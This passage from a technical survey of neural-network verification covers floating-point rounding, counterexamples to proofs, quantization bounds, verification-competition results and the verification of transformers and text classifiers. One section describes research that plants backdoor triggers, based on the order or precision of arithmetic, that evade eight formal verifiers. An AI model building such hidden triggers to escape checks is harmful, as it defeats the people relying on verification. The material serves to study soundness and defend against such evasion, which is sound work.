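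The choice of which neuron to split matters most when a network has many unstable neurons and each analysis is slow. On CIFAR-100, PyRAT's neuron splitting left more than half of the properties undecided. Lemesle and colleagues say the method depends heavily on which neurons it splits, and they plan to improve both the choice and the speed of each analysis.

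## Rounding error and the validity of a proof

The bounds in the previous sections assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of binary digits, so they round the result of each operation to fit. A 32-bit float has 24 significant binary digits, so just above 16,777,216 (2^24) it can represent only every second whole number. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216.

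The order of operations also matters. With 32-bit floats, evaluating from left to right, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, but 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 gives 1. With 64-bit floats, both give 1.

Rounding can invalidate a proof in two ways. The verifier's own rounding may make its bounds slightly too tight, so that they exclude a true output. The deployed network also rounds, perhaps with a different precision or order of addition, so it computes a slightly different function from the one the verifier analysed.

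### Rounding the bounds outward

ReluVal guards against errors in its bounds by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up (outward rounding). For 16,777,216 + 1, this gives the interval [16,777,216, 16,777,218], which contains the exact sum.

Wang and colleagues justify this with an example that fits fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of decimal places, rather than floating point. They take a neuron with the range [0.00000001, 0.00000002] and a precision of 10⁻⁷, so both ends round to 0 and stay 0 after multiplication by a weight of 1,000. A 32-bit float would store both ends accurately, because it keeps about seven significant digits even for numbers this small. Floating point loses accuracy when large numbers in a sum cancel, as in the example with 16,777,216. Symbolic intervals and zonotopes get their precision from cancellation, so they need this protection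 too.

Rounding a coefficient in one direction may not move an equation outward for every input. If x ranges over [−1, 1], a slightly larger coefficient raises the equation's value at x = 1 but lowers it at x = −1. A sound method can round the coefficient either way, then shift the constant outward by the largest error this could cause. A zonotope can store the same error in an extra noise term.

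The loss of precision is usually small. When a neuron adds 784 products in 32-bit arithmetic, outward rounding moves a bound by at most about 784 × 2⁻²³, or 0.01%, of the sum of the products' absolute values. Later layers can magnify this error, but Wang and colleagues found 32-bit floats precise enough for the ACAS Xu networks.

PyRAT uses the most pessimistic rounding for each operation. Lemesle and colleagues note that this mode runs only on CPUs and that users can switch it off for a faster analysis. PyRAT relies on GPUs for larger ReLU networks, and its developers' claim of floating-point soundness does not cover GPU runs.

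Wang and colleagues also report that some of Reluplex's counterexamples were false because of rounding. Running the network once on a false counterexample exposes the error, but a false proof goes unnoticed until someone finds an input that contradicts it.

### Finding counterexamples to finished proofs

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found such inputs for MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program and gives it to Gurobi. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then looked for images that MIPVerify would only just prove robust:

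1. Take a test image that MIPVerify has proved robust, and darken it until a further change in brightness of less than one part in ten million would make the proof fail.
2. Use MIPVerify to find an input in the region where the right label wins by almost the smallest margin.
3. Repeatedly make random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to that input's pixels without leaving the region, and keep those that reduce the margin when the real network runs. Rounding makes the margin fluctuate, and sometimes it drops below zero.

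They tested 32 images from each collection with five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, 66 of them on CIFAR-10, they found a misclassified input that MIPVerify had proved could not exist. The attack succeeded most often, in 32 of 64 cases, against the implementation that used the Winograd algorithm, which computes convolutions faster but with larger rounding errors.

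The darkened images are artificial, since Jia and Rinard chose them to lie at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), an independent study of the same weakness, reports counterexamples within the certified radius of unaltered test images.

The attack failed against CROWN on the ordinary MNIST network. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original images robust but none of the darkened ones, because its over-approximation error was larger than their tiny margins. The imprecision of an incomplete verifier therefore gives it some unintended protection from rounding errors.

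Jia and Rinard still got a wrong result from CROWN by designing a network for the purpose. In exact arithmetic, the network's last hidden neuron is just barely off throughout the region, so it outputs 0, which the network compares with a constant score of 10⁻⁷. CROWN combines the weights of layers whose ReLUs are always on, so it rounds differently from the network, which computes the layers one by one. Small random changes to the input turned the last neuron on and changed the label in all five implementations. Symbolic intervals also combine weights in this way when they keep the equations of stable neurons.

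Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 gives no guarantee, because a network can multiply its scores by 10⁷ and turn a tiny rounding error into a large difference. Exact solvers would give a guarantee only if the deployed network also computed exactly.

They also suggest restricting activations to multiples of s₀ and weights to multiples of s₁, so that every exact product and sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the rounding error stays below half of s₀s₁, the computer can remove it by rounding each sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁.

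### When the deployed network adds in a different order

Outward rounding keeps the exact result inside the verifier's bounds, but the deployed network's rounded result may still lie outside them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove this for interval arithmetic and zonotopes. Consider the sum

1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216

in 32-bit arithmetic. From left to right, the result is 4. No step needs rounding, so outward rounding gives the interval [4, 4]. If the deployed network starts with 16,777,216 instead, each 1 disappears and the result is 0, which is outside the interval. Outward rounding would have given [0, 8] if the verifier had used this second order too.

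Szász and colleagues built neurons of this kind into an MNIST network as triggers for a backdoor. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when the trigger was off and 0.11% when it was on. One type of trigger detects the precision of the arithmetic, and three detect the order of addition. The researchers tested eight verifiers on 100 images per network and counted a verifier as detecting the backdoor only if it proved none of the images robust.

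| What triggers the backdoor | Detected by | Missed by |
|---|---|---|
| precision | none | all eight |
| order, easiest to detect | all eight | none |
| order, harder to detect | DeepZ, RefineZono, DeepPoly, RefinePoly | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| order, hardest to detect | none | all eight |

They consider the four successes in the third row lucky, perhaps because the verifier used wider intervals or added terms in a different order.

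Ordinary changes in how a network runs can activate these triggers. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, the network with the easiest trigger had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten together. The hardest trigger did not activate in any of the eight environments tested, so the verifiers' failure on that network involves an order of operations that is possible but that nobody observed.

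All of these networks were built deliberately, with weights that training would be unlikely to produce, so the results don't show that proofs about ordinary networks are often wrong. The results matter most when somebody uses a verifier to decide whether to trust a network from an unknown source.

Szász and colleagues regard Jia and Rinard's work as an attack on particular verifiers that succeeds only if the verifier and the network use different precisions. Their own triggers, which depend on the order of operations, don't need such a difference. They prove that interval arithmetic is sound for a deployed network if the arithmetic follows the network's fixed order, precision and rounding, but they don't propose a verifier that avoids the problem. If the order can vary, the verifier would need to find an order that gives the smallest or largest result, which they suspect is NP-hard.

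A coarser bound can cover every order of addition without a search. The rounding error in a sum of n 32-bit floats is at most about (n − 1)·2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever order the computer adds them in. For the six terms above this is about 10, so the interval is roughly [−6, 14], which contains both 0 and 4. The interval is wide, and the bound doesn't apply to methods such as Winograd's, which change more than the order of addition.

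### Bounding the error of a quantized network

Engineers often quantize a network, deliberately rounding its weights and activations to integers of a few bits so that it runs on small devices. Integer addition gives the same result in any order unless a number overflows, but the quantized network can differ noticeably from the original.

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) uses zonotopes to bound the difference between a network and its quantized version. In the quantized network, each neuron rounds its input to a whole number of steps and clamps it to the range from 0 to a maximum C. Separate rules for rounding and clamping would add two noise terms per neuron, so the paper encloses both operations in one strip, which adds only one. If the input stays between 0 and C, the strip has slope 1 and extends half a step to either side.

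For an input z between −2 and 2 steps, with C larger than 2, the rule becomes

4z/7 + 3/7 + 5ε/7.

DeepZ's rule for an ordinary ReLU with the same range is z/2 + ½ + ½ε. Rounding thus increases the error term from ½ to 5/7 of a step. A constrained version also requires the output to lie between 0 and 2, the smallest and largest values it can take.

Debbas and colleagues compute one zonotope for the original network and one for the quantized network, then subtract one from the other. They tested ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits, with five radii around a single input point, and compared the results with those of DRA-Sym, an earlier method based on symbolic bounds. The table shows the average width of the error bounds, with radii in units of 1/256.

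| Radius | Zonotopes | Constrained zonotopes | DRA-Sym |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Constrained zonotopes gave the tightest average bounds at the two smallest radii, and DRA-Sym did at the other three. The ranking also depends on the number of bits. At radius 6, DRA-Sym was already tighter for 10-bit networks, with a width of 2.8 compared with 3.7. Ordinary zonotopes took 0.002 seconds on average, compared with 0.382 for constrained zonotopes and 0.564 for DRA-Sym.

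At larger radii, the width of the zonotope bounds probably reflects the imprecision of the analysis more than the effect of quantization. At radius 19, the width changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although finer rounding should bring the two networks closer together. A likely cause is that each network has its own zonotope, so their ReLU errors cannot cancel. Debbas and colleagues also give the two networks separate noise terms for their inputs, but sharing those terms barely changed the average width, which was 361.18 with sharing and 361.11 without.

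### Checking the answers in competitions

Rounding also makes it harder to judge a verifier's answers. The yearly competition used to accept counterexamples that broke the constraints by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, so one verifier could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In the running example, the output never exceeds 2 when both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. If the rules allowed x1 = 1.00001, the output at x2 = −1 would be 2.00001, which would count as a violation.

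In 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the original constraints exactly. They ran the network on that input in a fixed software environment. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was valid and could refute another verifier's proof. If the output missed a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the verifier that submitted it still received full points, but the counterexample could not refute a proof. The organisers kept this tolerance because a verifier and the reference software may round the same output differently.

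The rule makes the decision reproducible, but the reference software also rounds, so a different program might decide a borderline case the other way.

Checking proofs is harder when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a set of image-recognition problems for which no participant had found a counterexample. This result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) use this case in *SoundnessBench* to argue for test problems with known counterexamples.

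To make such problems, they choose a point near a training example and train the network to misclassify that point by a small margin. They also train it to resist attacks elsewhere, so that a quick search is unlikely to find the planted point. They then discard the cases where a stronger attack succeeds. The collection has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof for one of these cases must be wrong. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

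The α,β-CROWN team proposed versions of SoundnessBench for the 2025 and 2026 competitions. Kaulen and colleagues state that every problem in the 2025 version had a counterexample. The original collection also includes problems without planted counterexamples, so that developers cannot assume every property is false. Another competition benchmark with known answers, SAT ReLU, translates 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their hardness proof. These tests can reveal a bug, but passing them doesn't prove a verifier is sound.

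For the main track in 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 955 "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE means counterexample, for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox, and 1 each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. These counts include both wrong answers and claims of a violation that lacked a valid counterexample, even if the property was in fact false. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. nnenum's 58 are therefore not necessarily 58 false proofs, and the counts don't show how many of any verifier's faults came from rounding.

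The competition's organisers want verifiers to eventually supply proofs that a separate program can check. Some verifiers already do, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the technique is specific to particular verifiers and cannot test most others.

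## Which networks have been verified

The size of the largest network a verifier has handled, often used to describe its reach, means little without the input region, the training method and the time limit. Size is counted in neurons or in parameters (the weights and added constants). Results from the 2026 verification competition, reported by Ladner and colleagues, show that size and difficulty are only weakly related. The table gives the number of problems that two of the leading verifiers left undecided. α,β-CROWN uses backward linear bounds, and PyRAT uses zonotopes.

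| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Undecided by α,β-CROWN | Undecided by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 0 | 72 |
| vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 77 | 130 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 40 | 81 |
| two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 3 |

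The lattice networks, which are built from many small linear functions, have up to 67 million parameters, but many of these are zero and the networks have only two inputs to split. The drone controller has only 275 parameters, yet just two of the thirteen verifiers proved anything about it. Its properties cover whole rings of states around the drone's target, whereas a robustness property covers a small neighbourhood of one input.

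The radius matters as much as the number of inputs. In the MetaRoom benchmark, networks with up to 7.4 million parameters recognise objects in a room while the camera moves by a tiny amount, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The zonotope verifier CORA proved 90 of the benchmark's 100 properties. CORA has no listed results for the CIFAR-100 classifiers, which have fewer inputs and at most half as many parameters.

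Even networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. Li and Nguyen's tool ReluSplitter makes some of a network's stable neurons unstable without changing its outputs. They built a competition benchmark of 120 problems from original and rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN proved 96 of the properties, PyRAT proved 70, and SuperSimple, a verifier that never splits into cases, proved 28.

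### How much memory the bounds need

Memory limits the size of network too, and here the three kinds of bounds differ. Take a layer that produces 16 channels of 32 × 32 values from a colour image with 3,072 inputs. It has 16,384 neurons. Suppose that every input can vary and that 10,000 earlier neurons are unstable. A zonotope then has 13,072 generators, each with one weight for every neuron in the layer. At four bytes per weight, this single layer takes

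16,384 × 13,072 × 4 bytes ≈ 0.86 GB.

Neurify stores two equations per neuron, which take 0.40 GB regardless of how many neurons are unstable. Error-based symbolic intervals need as much memory as the zonotope because they store a table of error terms.

A backward pass that bounds only one output needs little memory because it stores one coefficient for each neuron in the layer it has reached, or about 66 kB for a layer of 16,384 neurons. But the verifier also needs a pass for each hidden neuron. If it runs these passes for all 16,384 neurons in a layer at once, and the layer below is just as wide, it has to store 16,384 × 16,384 coefficients.

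| Method | Memory for the layer |
|---|---|
| Neurify's symbolic intervals | 0.40 GB |
| zonotope or error-based symbolic intervals | 0.86 GB |
| backward bounds, all neurons at once | 1.07 GB |
| backward bounds, 1,000 neurons at a time | 0.07 GB |

The figures for backward bounds cover one set of bounds, either lower or upper. Processing neurons in batches slows the method only if the processor could have handled more at once. The verifier can also skip neurons that a quicker method has already shown to be stable. A zonotope verifier can't divide its work as freely, because later layers need all the generators to cancel shared errors. It can merge generators instead, but this loses some precision.

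Case splitting increases the memory needed. Ten of the thirteen verifiers in 2026 ran on a machine whose graphics processor has 24 GB of memory, which would hold about 28 copies of the example zonotope if it held nothing else. To bound thousands of cases together, a verifier needs a far smaller description of each case.

These figures assume that the program stores every weight, including zeros. In an early convolutional layer, each pixel affects only the neurons near it, so most weights are zero and a program can leave them out. The developers of nnenum, a star-set verifier, changed how it handles convolutions in 2026 to save memory this way.

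The number of inputs that can vary has an even larger effect on VGG16, a photograph classifier whose first layer has about 3.2 million neurons. One generator for that layer takes 13 MB, so 150,528 generators, one for each input value, would take 1.9 terabytes if all the zeros were stored. The number of pixels the property allows to change can therefore determine whether verifying the network is feasible.

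### Neurify's networks in 2018

Wang and colleagues tested Neurify on nine kinds of network, allowing one hour per property on an eight-core machine. These included the Drebin networks, which classify Android apps as harmless or malicious, and DAVE, which computes a steering angle from a camera image.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | What may change | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
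| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | flight situation | 141 | 37 | 0 |
| MNIST, small | 784 | 48 | every pixel | 267 | 233 | 0 |
| MNIST, medium | 784 | 100 | every pixel | 271 | 194 | 35 |
| MNIST, large | 784 | 1,024 | every pixel | 322 | 41 | 137 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 784 | 4,804 | every pixel | 91 | 476 | 233 |
| Drebin, small | 545,334 | 100 | app permissions | 458 | 21 | 21 |
| Drebin, medium | 545,334 | 210 | app permissions | 437 | 22 | 41 |
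| Drebin, large | 545,334 | 400 | app permissions | 297 | 27 | 176 |
| DAVE | 30,000 | 10,276 | pixels, brightness or contrast | 80 | 82 | 58 |

As discussed under neuron splitting, the numbers of proofs and counterexamples for the convolutional MNIST network may be swapped. For the Drebin networks, a more detailed table in the paper reverses the summary's two outcomes, giving 21 proofs and 458 violations for the smallest network. The summary is probably right. In the detailed table, the share of apps labelled "safe" rises from 0% to 12% as the column headings go from 10 to 200. If the headings count the features that may change, a higher number can only create more violations, so that table's labels must be swapped.

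The Drebin networks have by far the most inputs, at 545,334, but the property only lets an attacker add permissions to an app, so most inputs stay fixed and don't widen the bounds.

The largest network was DAVE, a driving network with more than 10,000 ReLUs. Wang and colleagues called Neurify the first formal tool to check various safety properties of a driving network that large. They tested on ten images whether the steering angle stayed within 30 degrees of its original value, including when every pixel could change independently.

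| Radius | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuted | 0% | 20% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Undecided | 50% | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

With ten images, these percentages amount to six proofs, five of them at radius 1. The other 74 of the 80 proofs are for other kinds of change. For example, Neurify proved the property for all ten images when the brightness could change by up to 10 steps, but found a counterexample for every image when each pixel could change by 10 steps independently. A brightness change moves all the pixels together, so the region is a single line through the 30,000-dimensional input space, and the verifier can cut that line into short pieces.

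Neurify's verification of a network with 10,276 ReLUs was an advance in 2018, but it consisted of a few proofs at a radius of one or two steps and many more along one-dimensional paths. These proofs don't establish that Neurify could prove robustness for most images at radii that people would consider useful.

### The 2026 competition

The main part of the 2026 competition, called the regular track, had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems in total. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran all the verifiers on rented machines of equal cost, using settings that each team supplied.

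A correct proof and a valid counterexample earned the same number of points. Proofs are the better measure of bounding and splitting, because verifiers find many counterexamples just by searching for a bad input. For example, SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen built as a minimal baseline, runs a gradient-based search for counterexamples, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once each and stops if both fail. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs.

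| Verifier | Main method | Properties proved | Benchmarks with at least one proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | backward linear bounds | 1,982 | 23 |
| Vibecheck | a mixture, including zonotopes and star sets | 1,947 | 23 |
| NeuralSAT | bounding with clause learning | 1,639 | 22 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | 1,586 | 22 |
| NNV | star sets | 1,028 | 14 |
| CORA | zonotopes | 878 | 12 |
| nnenum | star sets | 683 | 10 |
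| SuperSimple | backward linear bounds, no splitting | 544 | 12 |

Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second overall and received no penalties for incorrect results. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines zonotopes, star sets, adjustable ReLU slopes and an exact solver with case splitting on a graphics processor.

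Some results in the competition's "proved" column are not proofs. SobolBox, which isn't in the table, has 204 results in that column. It samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values, and reports that a property holds if the range it finds satisfies the property. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound, since the search may miss the true extreme. NNV has a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and its total may include results from that method.

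A large share of the totals also comes from one benchmark, safeNLP, which tests two small text classifiers. It supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 problems and 418 of α,β-CROWN's 1,982 proofs.

CORA and nnenum competed on fewer benchmarks than the leaders. nnenum's developers listed twelve. CORA's team listed seventeen, but only thirteen of them have results for CORA. Ladner and colleagues leave a verifier out of a benchmark's results if it timed out on every problem, which probably happened to CORA on the other four: CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, NN4Sys (networks for databases and video streaming), and a set of networks trained for provable robustness.

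Dividing the benchmarks into those with results for CORA and those without makes the comparison fairer.

| Verifier | Proofs on the 13 benchmarks with results for CORA | Proofs on the other 11 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,062 | 920 |
| PyRAT | 1,015 | 571 |
| CORA | 878 | 0 |

On the thirteen benchmarks, PyRAT proved 96% as many properties as α,β-CROWN, and CORA proved 83% as many. Most of the networks in these benchmarks have few inputs or are only moderately large. The gap is much wider on the other eleven benchmarks, which include the large image classifiers, the transformers and the drone controller.

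The choice of benchmarks may explain part of that gap. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24, including CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, the vision transformers and the drone controller. Any team may propose benchmarks and adjust its settings to the published benchmarks. A user with a new network would have to find good settings without that preparation.

PyRAT did better on some properties in a separate extended track, which used a new file format that can describe relations between several networks or several inputs. On one set of 50 problems about ACAS Xu networks, PyRAT proved 40 properties, compared with 46 for α,β-CROWN, 34 for Vibecheck and 28 for CORA. PyRAT's developers attribute this to its zonotopes, whose shared noise terms track the relations between different inputs and networks.

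### From ACAS Xu to large image classifiers

The ACAS Xu networks no longer distinguish the best verifiers from one another. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each decided all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. The first 45 problems in the results appear to test property 1, which concerns a distant, slower intruder. PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds on each, a little over a minute in total. ReluVal needed about four hours for this property in 2018, though faster hardware accounts for some of the difference.

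The table shows how many properties five verifiers proved on ACAS Xu and on four sets of image classifiers. A dash means Ladner and colleagues list no result for that verifier.

| Networks | Problems | Average time limit | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NNV | CORA | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 s | 139 | 139 | 130 | 137 | 54 |
| seven layers of 250 neurons | 180 | 30 s | 25 | 24 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
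| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 s | 127 | 88 | 93 | – | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 100 s | 139 | 75 | 80 | – | 0 |
| VGG16 | 18 | 20 min | 18 | 15 | – | – | – |

The networks with seven layers of 250 neurons belong to a benchmark also called CORA, because the verifier's team proposed it. The benchmark has nine networks, one for each combination of three image collections and three training methods: ordinary, interval and set-based. α,β-CROWN refuted 127 of the 180 properties, proved 25 and left 28 undecided. SuperSimple proved 21 without splitting, so α,β-CROWN gained only four more proofs from splitting in the short time available. These totals combine the three training methods and therefore don't show how much set-based training helped.

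By contrast, on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, α,β-CROWN proved 266 properties and SuperSimple proved none. The benchmark designers had removed images that CROWN could prove robust on its own, so nearly all the remaining images needed splitting or better bounds. Because of this filtering, α,β-CROWN's 127 proofs out of 200 on CIFAR-100 understate the share of all CIFAR-100 images it could prove robust for the networks tested.

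These networks have realistic designs. The larger CIFAR-100 network is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with residual connections. But their developers used CROWN during training, which keeps CROWN's bounds tight. A ResNet-18 trained only for accuracy could be much harder to verify.

VGG16 has the most parameters of any network in the competition. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. The properties range from changing a single input value to changing all 150,528, so the scores cover both small and large input regions. Each property has a time limit of 20 minutes, compared with 100 seconds for a CIFAR-100 image.

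No verifier proved any property on one image benchmark, which consists of three networks that recognise traffic signs. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, at radii from 1 to 15, and the other nine remained undecided. To be compact enough for small devices, the networks replace most of their internal values with −1 or 1, using a function that jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. A neuron whose input range includes zero can therefore output either value, however narrow the range is, and halving the region doesn't reduce the error at that neuron until the sign of its input is fixed.

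### Networks trained for provable robustness

Training can make a network much easier to verify, but verification still takes a lot of computation. Kaulen trained six convolutional image classifiers with a recent method that combines interval bounds with adversarial examples. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, accuracy refers to unchanged images, and radii are in units of 1/255.

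| Images | Radius | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

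In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 images were still undecided at the limit. Those images alone account for about 35 days of computation.

For a fixed network, a larger radius usually makes proofs harder, but here the networks trained for a radius of 8 had far fewer undecided images than those trained for a radius of 2. Training for a larger radius keeps the network's bounds tight over a larger region, so the verifier has less work to do. It also lowers accuracy, from about 84% to 57%.

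The undecided images also make it impossible to rank the two networks trained for radius 2. The wide network is robust on at least 60.28% and at most 74.61% of the test images, depending on how many of the undecided ones it is robust on. For the network of standard width, the range is 66.04% to 72.62%, so the wide network may be the more robust of the two even though its proved figure is lower.

Kaulen turned these results into a competition benchmark of 60 problems. For each network he chose seven images that α,β-CROWN had decided, most of them slowly, and three on which it had timed out. With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the properties, Vibecheck 22, NeuralSAT 16 and PyRAT 6. No other verifier proved any. Because Kaulen selected the images by α,β-CROWN's running time, the benchmark is a good test of progress on hard problems, but its success rates are weak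 evidence about typical images.

### Transformers

Transformers, the design behind current language models, contain steps that ReLU networks lack. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and represents each as a list of numbers. In a step called attention, it multiplies numbers from one token by numbers from another to compute scores for how strongly each token should influence the others. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

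Both factors in such a product depend on the input, so the product isn't linear even when every ReLU is stable. Suppose a zonotope represents the factors as x = 2 + ε₁ and y = 3 + ε₂. Their product is

xy = 6 + 3ε₁ + 2ε₂ + ε₁ε₂.

Zonotopes lose precision when two variables are multiplied. If x = 3 + ε₁ and y = 2 + ε₂, with ε₁ and ε₂ each in [−1, 1], then xy = 6 + 2ε₁ + 3ε₂ + ε₁ε₂. The last term ranges over [−1, 1], and an ordinary zonotope has to replace it with a new noise term. The computed range of the product is then [0, 12], while the true range is [2, 12]. A transformer computes such products for every pair of tokens, then passes the results through exponentials and a division, which add more error. Splitting ReLUs by sign doesn't remove any of these errors.

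Bonaert and colleagues developed a zonotope method for transformers in 2021, in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*. The transformer benchmark in the 2026 competition still used very small networks. Its two networks classify CIFAR-10 images and have two or three layers, three attention heads (attention steps that run in parallel) and about 70,000 parameters. They divide each 32 × 32 image into 4 or 16 patches, so there are few pairs of tokens. They classify about 60% of unchanged images correctly. The designers also replaced layer normalisation, a usual step in transformers, with a simpler step that is linear once training ends.

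The properties cover changes of one step out of 255 to every pixel. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the benchmark, removed most images for which an attack found a counterexample and those whose properties a CROWN-like method could easily prove. With a limit of 100 seconds, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 remaining properties, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63.

ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proving all 200. This may be right, since a strong attack had found no counterexample to most of them, but it needs independent confirmation. ACT proved only 35 properties on CIFAR-100, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and on another benchmark it received penalties on seven of the eight problems that had a counterexample. The transformer benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. Nearly all the problems with known counterexamples are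 gone, so a program that always answered "proved" could get full marks.

### Text classifiers and language models

Verifying a property of text requires a region of inputs, but sentences don't form a continuous range as pixel values do. Verification therefore usually uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent text. In the safeNLP benchmark, variations of a sentence that keep its meaning are generated, and each is converted to an embedding of 30 numbers. The region is the smallest box that contains all these embeddings, and the verifier has to prove that a small classifier with 128 ReLUs gives the same answer throughout it. One of the benchmark's two classifiers detects when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human, and the other detects medical questions.

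α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 1,080 of these problems within 20 seconds each, proving 418 properties and refuting 662. PyRAT proved 387 and CORA 258. The proofs cover only the small classifier, since the language model that produces the embeddings is outside the analysis. The boxes are also an imperfect substitute for meaning. They contain many points that aren't the embedding of any sentence, so a counterexample may not correspond to anything a user could write. Conversely, a variation that the designers didn't generate may fall outside the box and escape the proof.

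In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use verification inside language models to bound how far a replacement network can differ from the original when somebody rephrases the input. Researchers train such replacements because a single neuron in the original may respond to many unrelated things, which often makes it hard to interpret directly. In the replacement, only a few neurons are active at a time, and each of these is easier to label. Bounding this difference is a narrower problem than verifying that the model's answers are correct.

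For each word in a sentence, they take the embeddings of its synonyms and form the smallest convex set that contains them. The input region is all combinations of points from these sets, so it covers every combination of synonyms without listing them. They then join the original part of the model and its replacement into one network that outputs the difference, much as PyRAT adds a layer to subtract two scores. A verifier tries to prove that no entry of the difference exceeds a limit δ, and they repeat the query with different values of δ to narrow down the smallest one it can prove. Attacks give a lower bound on the same quantity.

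The tests covered GPT-2, an early language model that represents each token by 768 numbers, and other small models. At layer 1 of GPT-2, the proven limit was typically below 1 for a sparse autoencoder, a kind of replacement network that tries to reproduce the layer's values. This isn't especially tight, because rephrasing the input changes the model's own values by similar amounts. Both the limits and the differences found by attacks grew in later layers, so looseness can't be the only reason the limits grew.

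Set-based training, which keeps the computed output set small, lowered the proved limit at layer 6 by about 90%. Even so, the verifier could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features (labelled neurons in the replacement network) that they would remain among the most active after rephrasing. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

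Ladner and Althoff analyse each layer of GPT-2 separately because, they state, verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. These results are therefore not a proof about the model as a whole. For a later layer, they run rephrased sentences through the model and use a convex set around the values that reach that layer as its input region. A bound for that layer holds throughout this set, but the original input region also contains points that aren't sentences, and these may produce values outside the set.

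They hope to eventually carry the input region through every layer, including the attention steps. In the same month, Duong, Le and Nguyen, who develop NeuralSAT, published *ZonoGPT*, which also aims at large GPT models. A proof for a complete model would have to keep the bounds tight through all its layers, whereas the competition's two CIFAR-10 transformers have only two or three.
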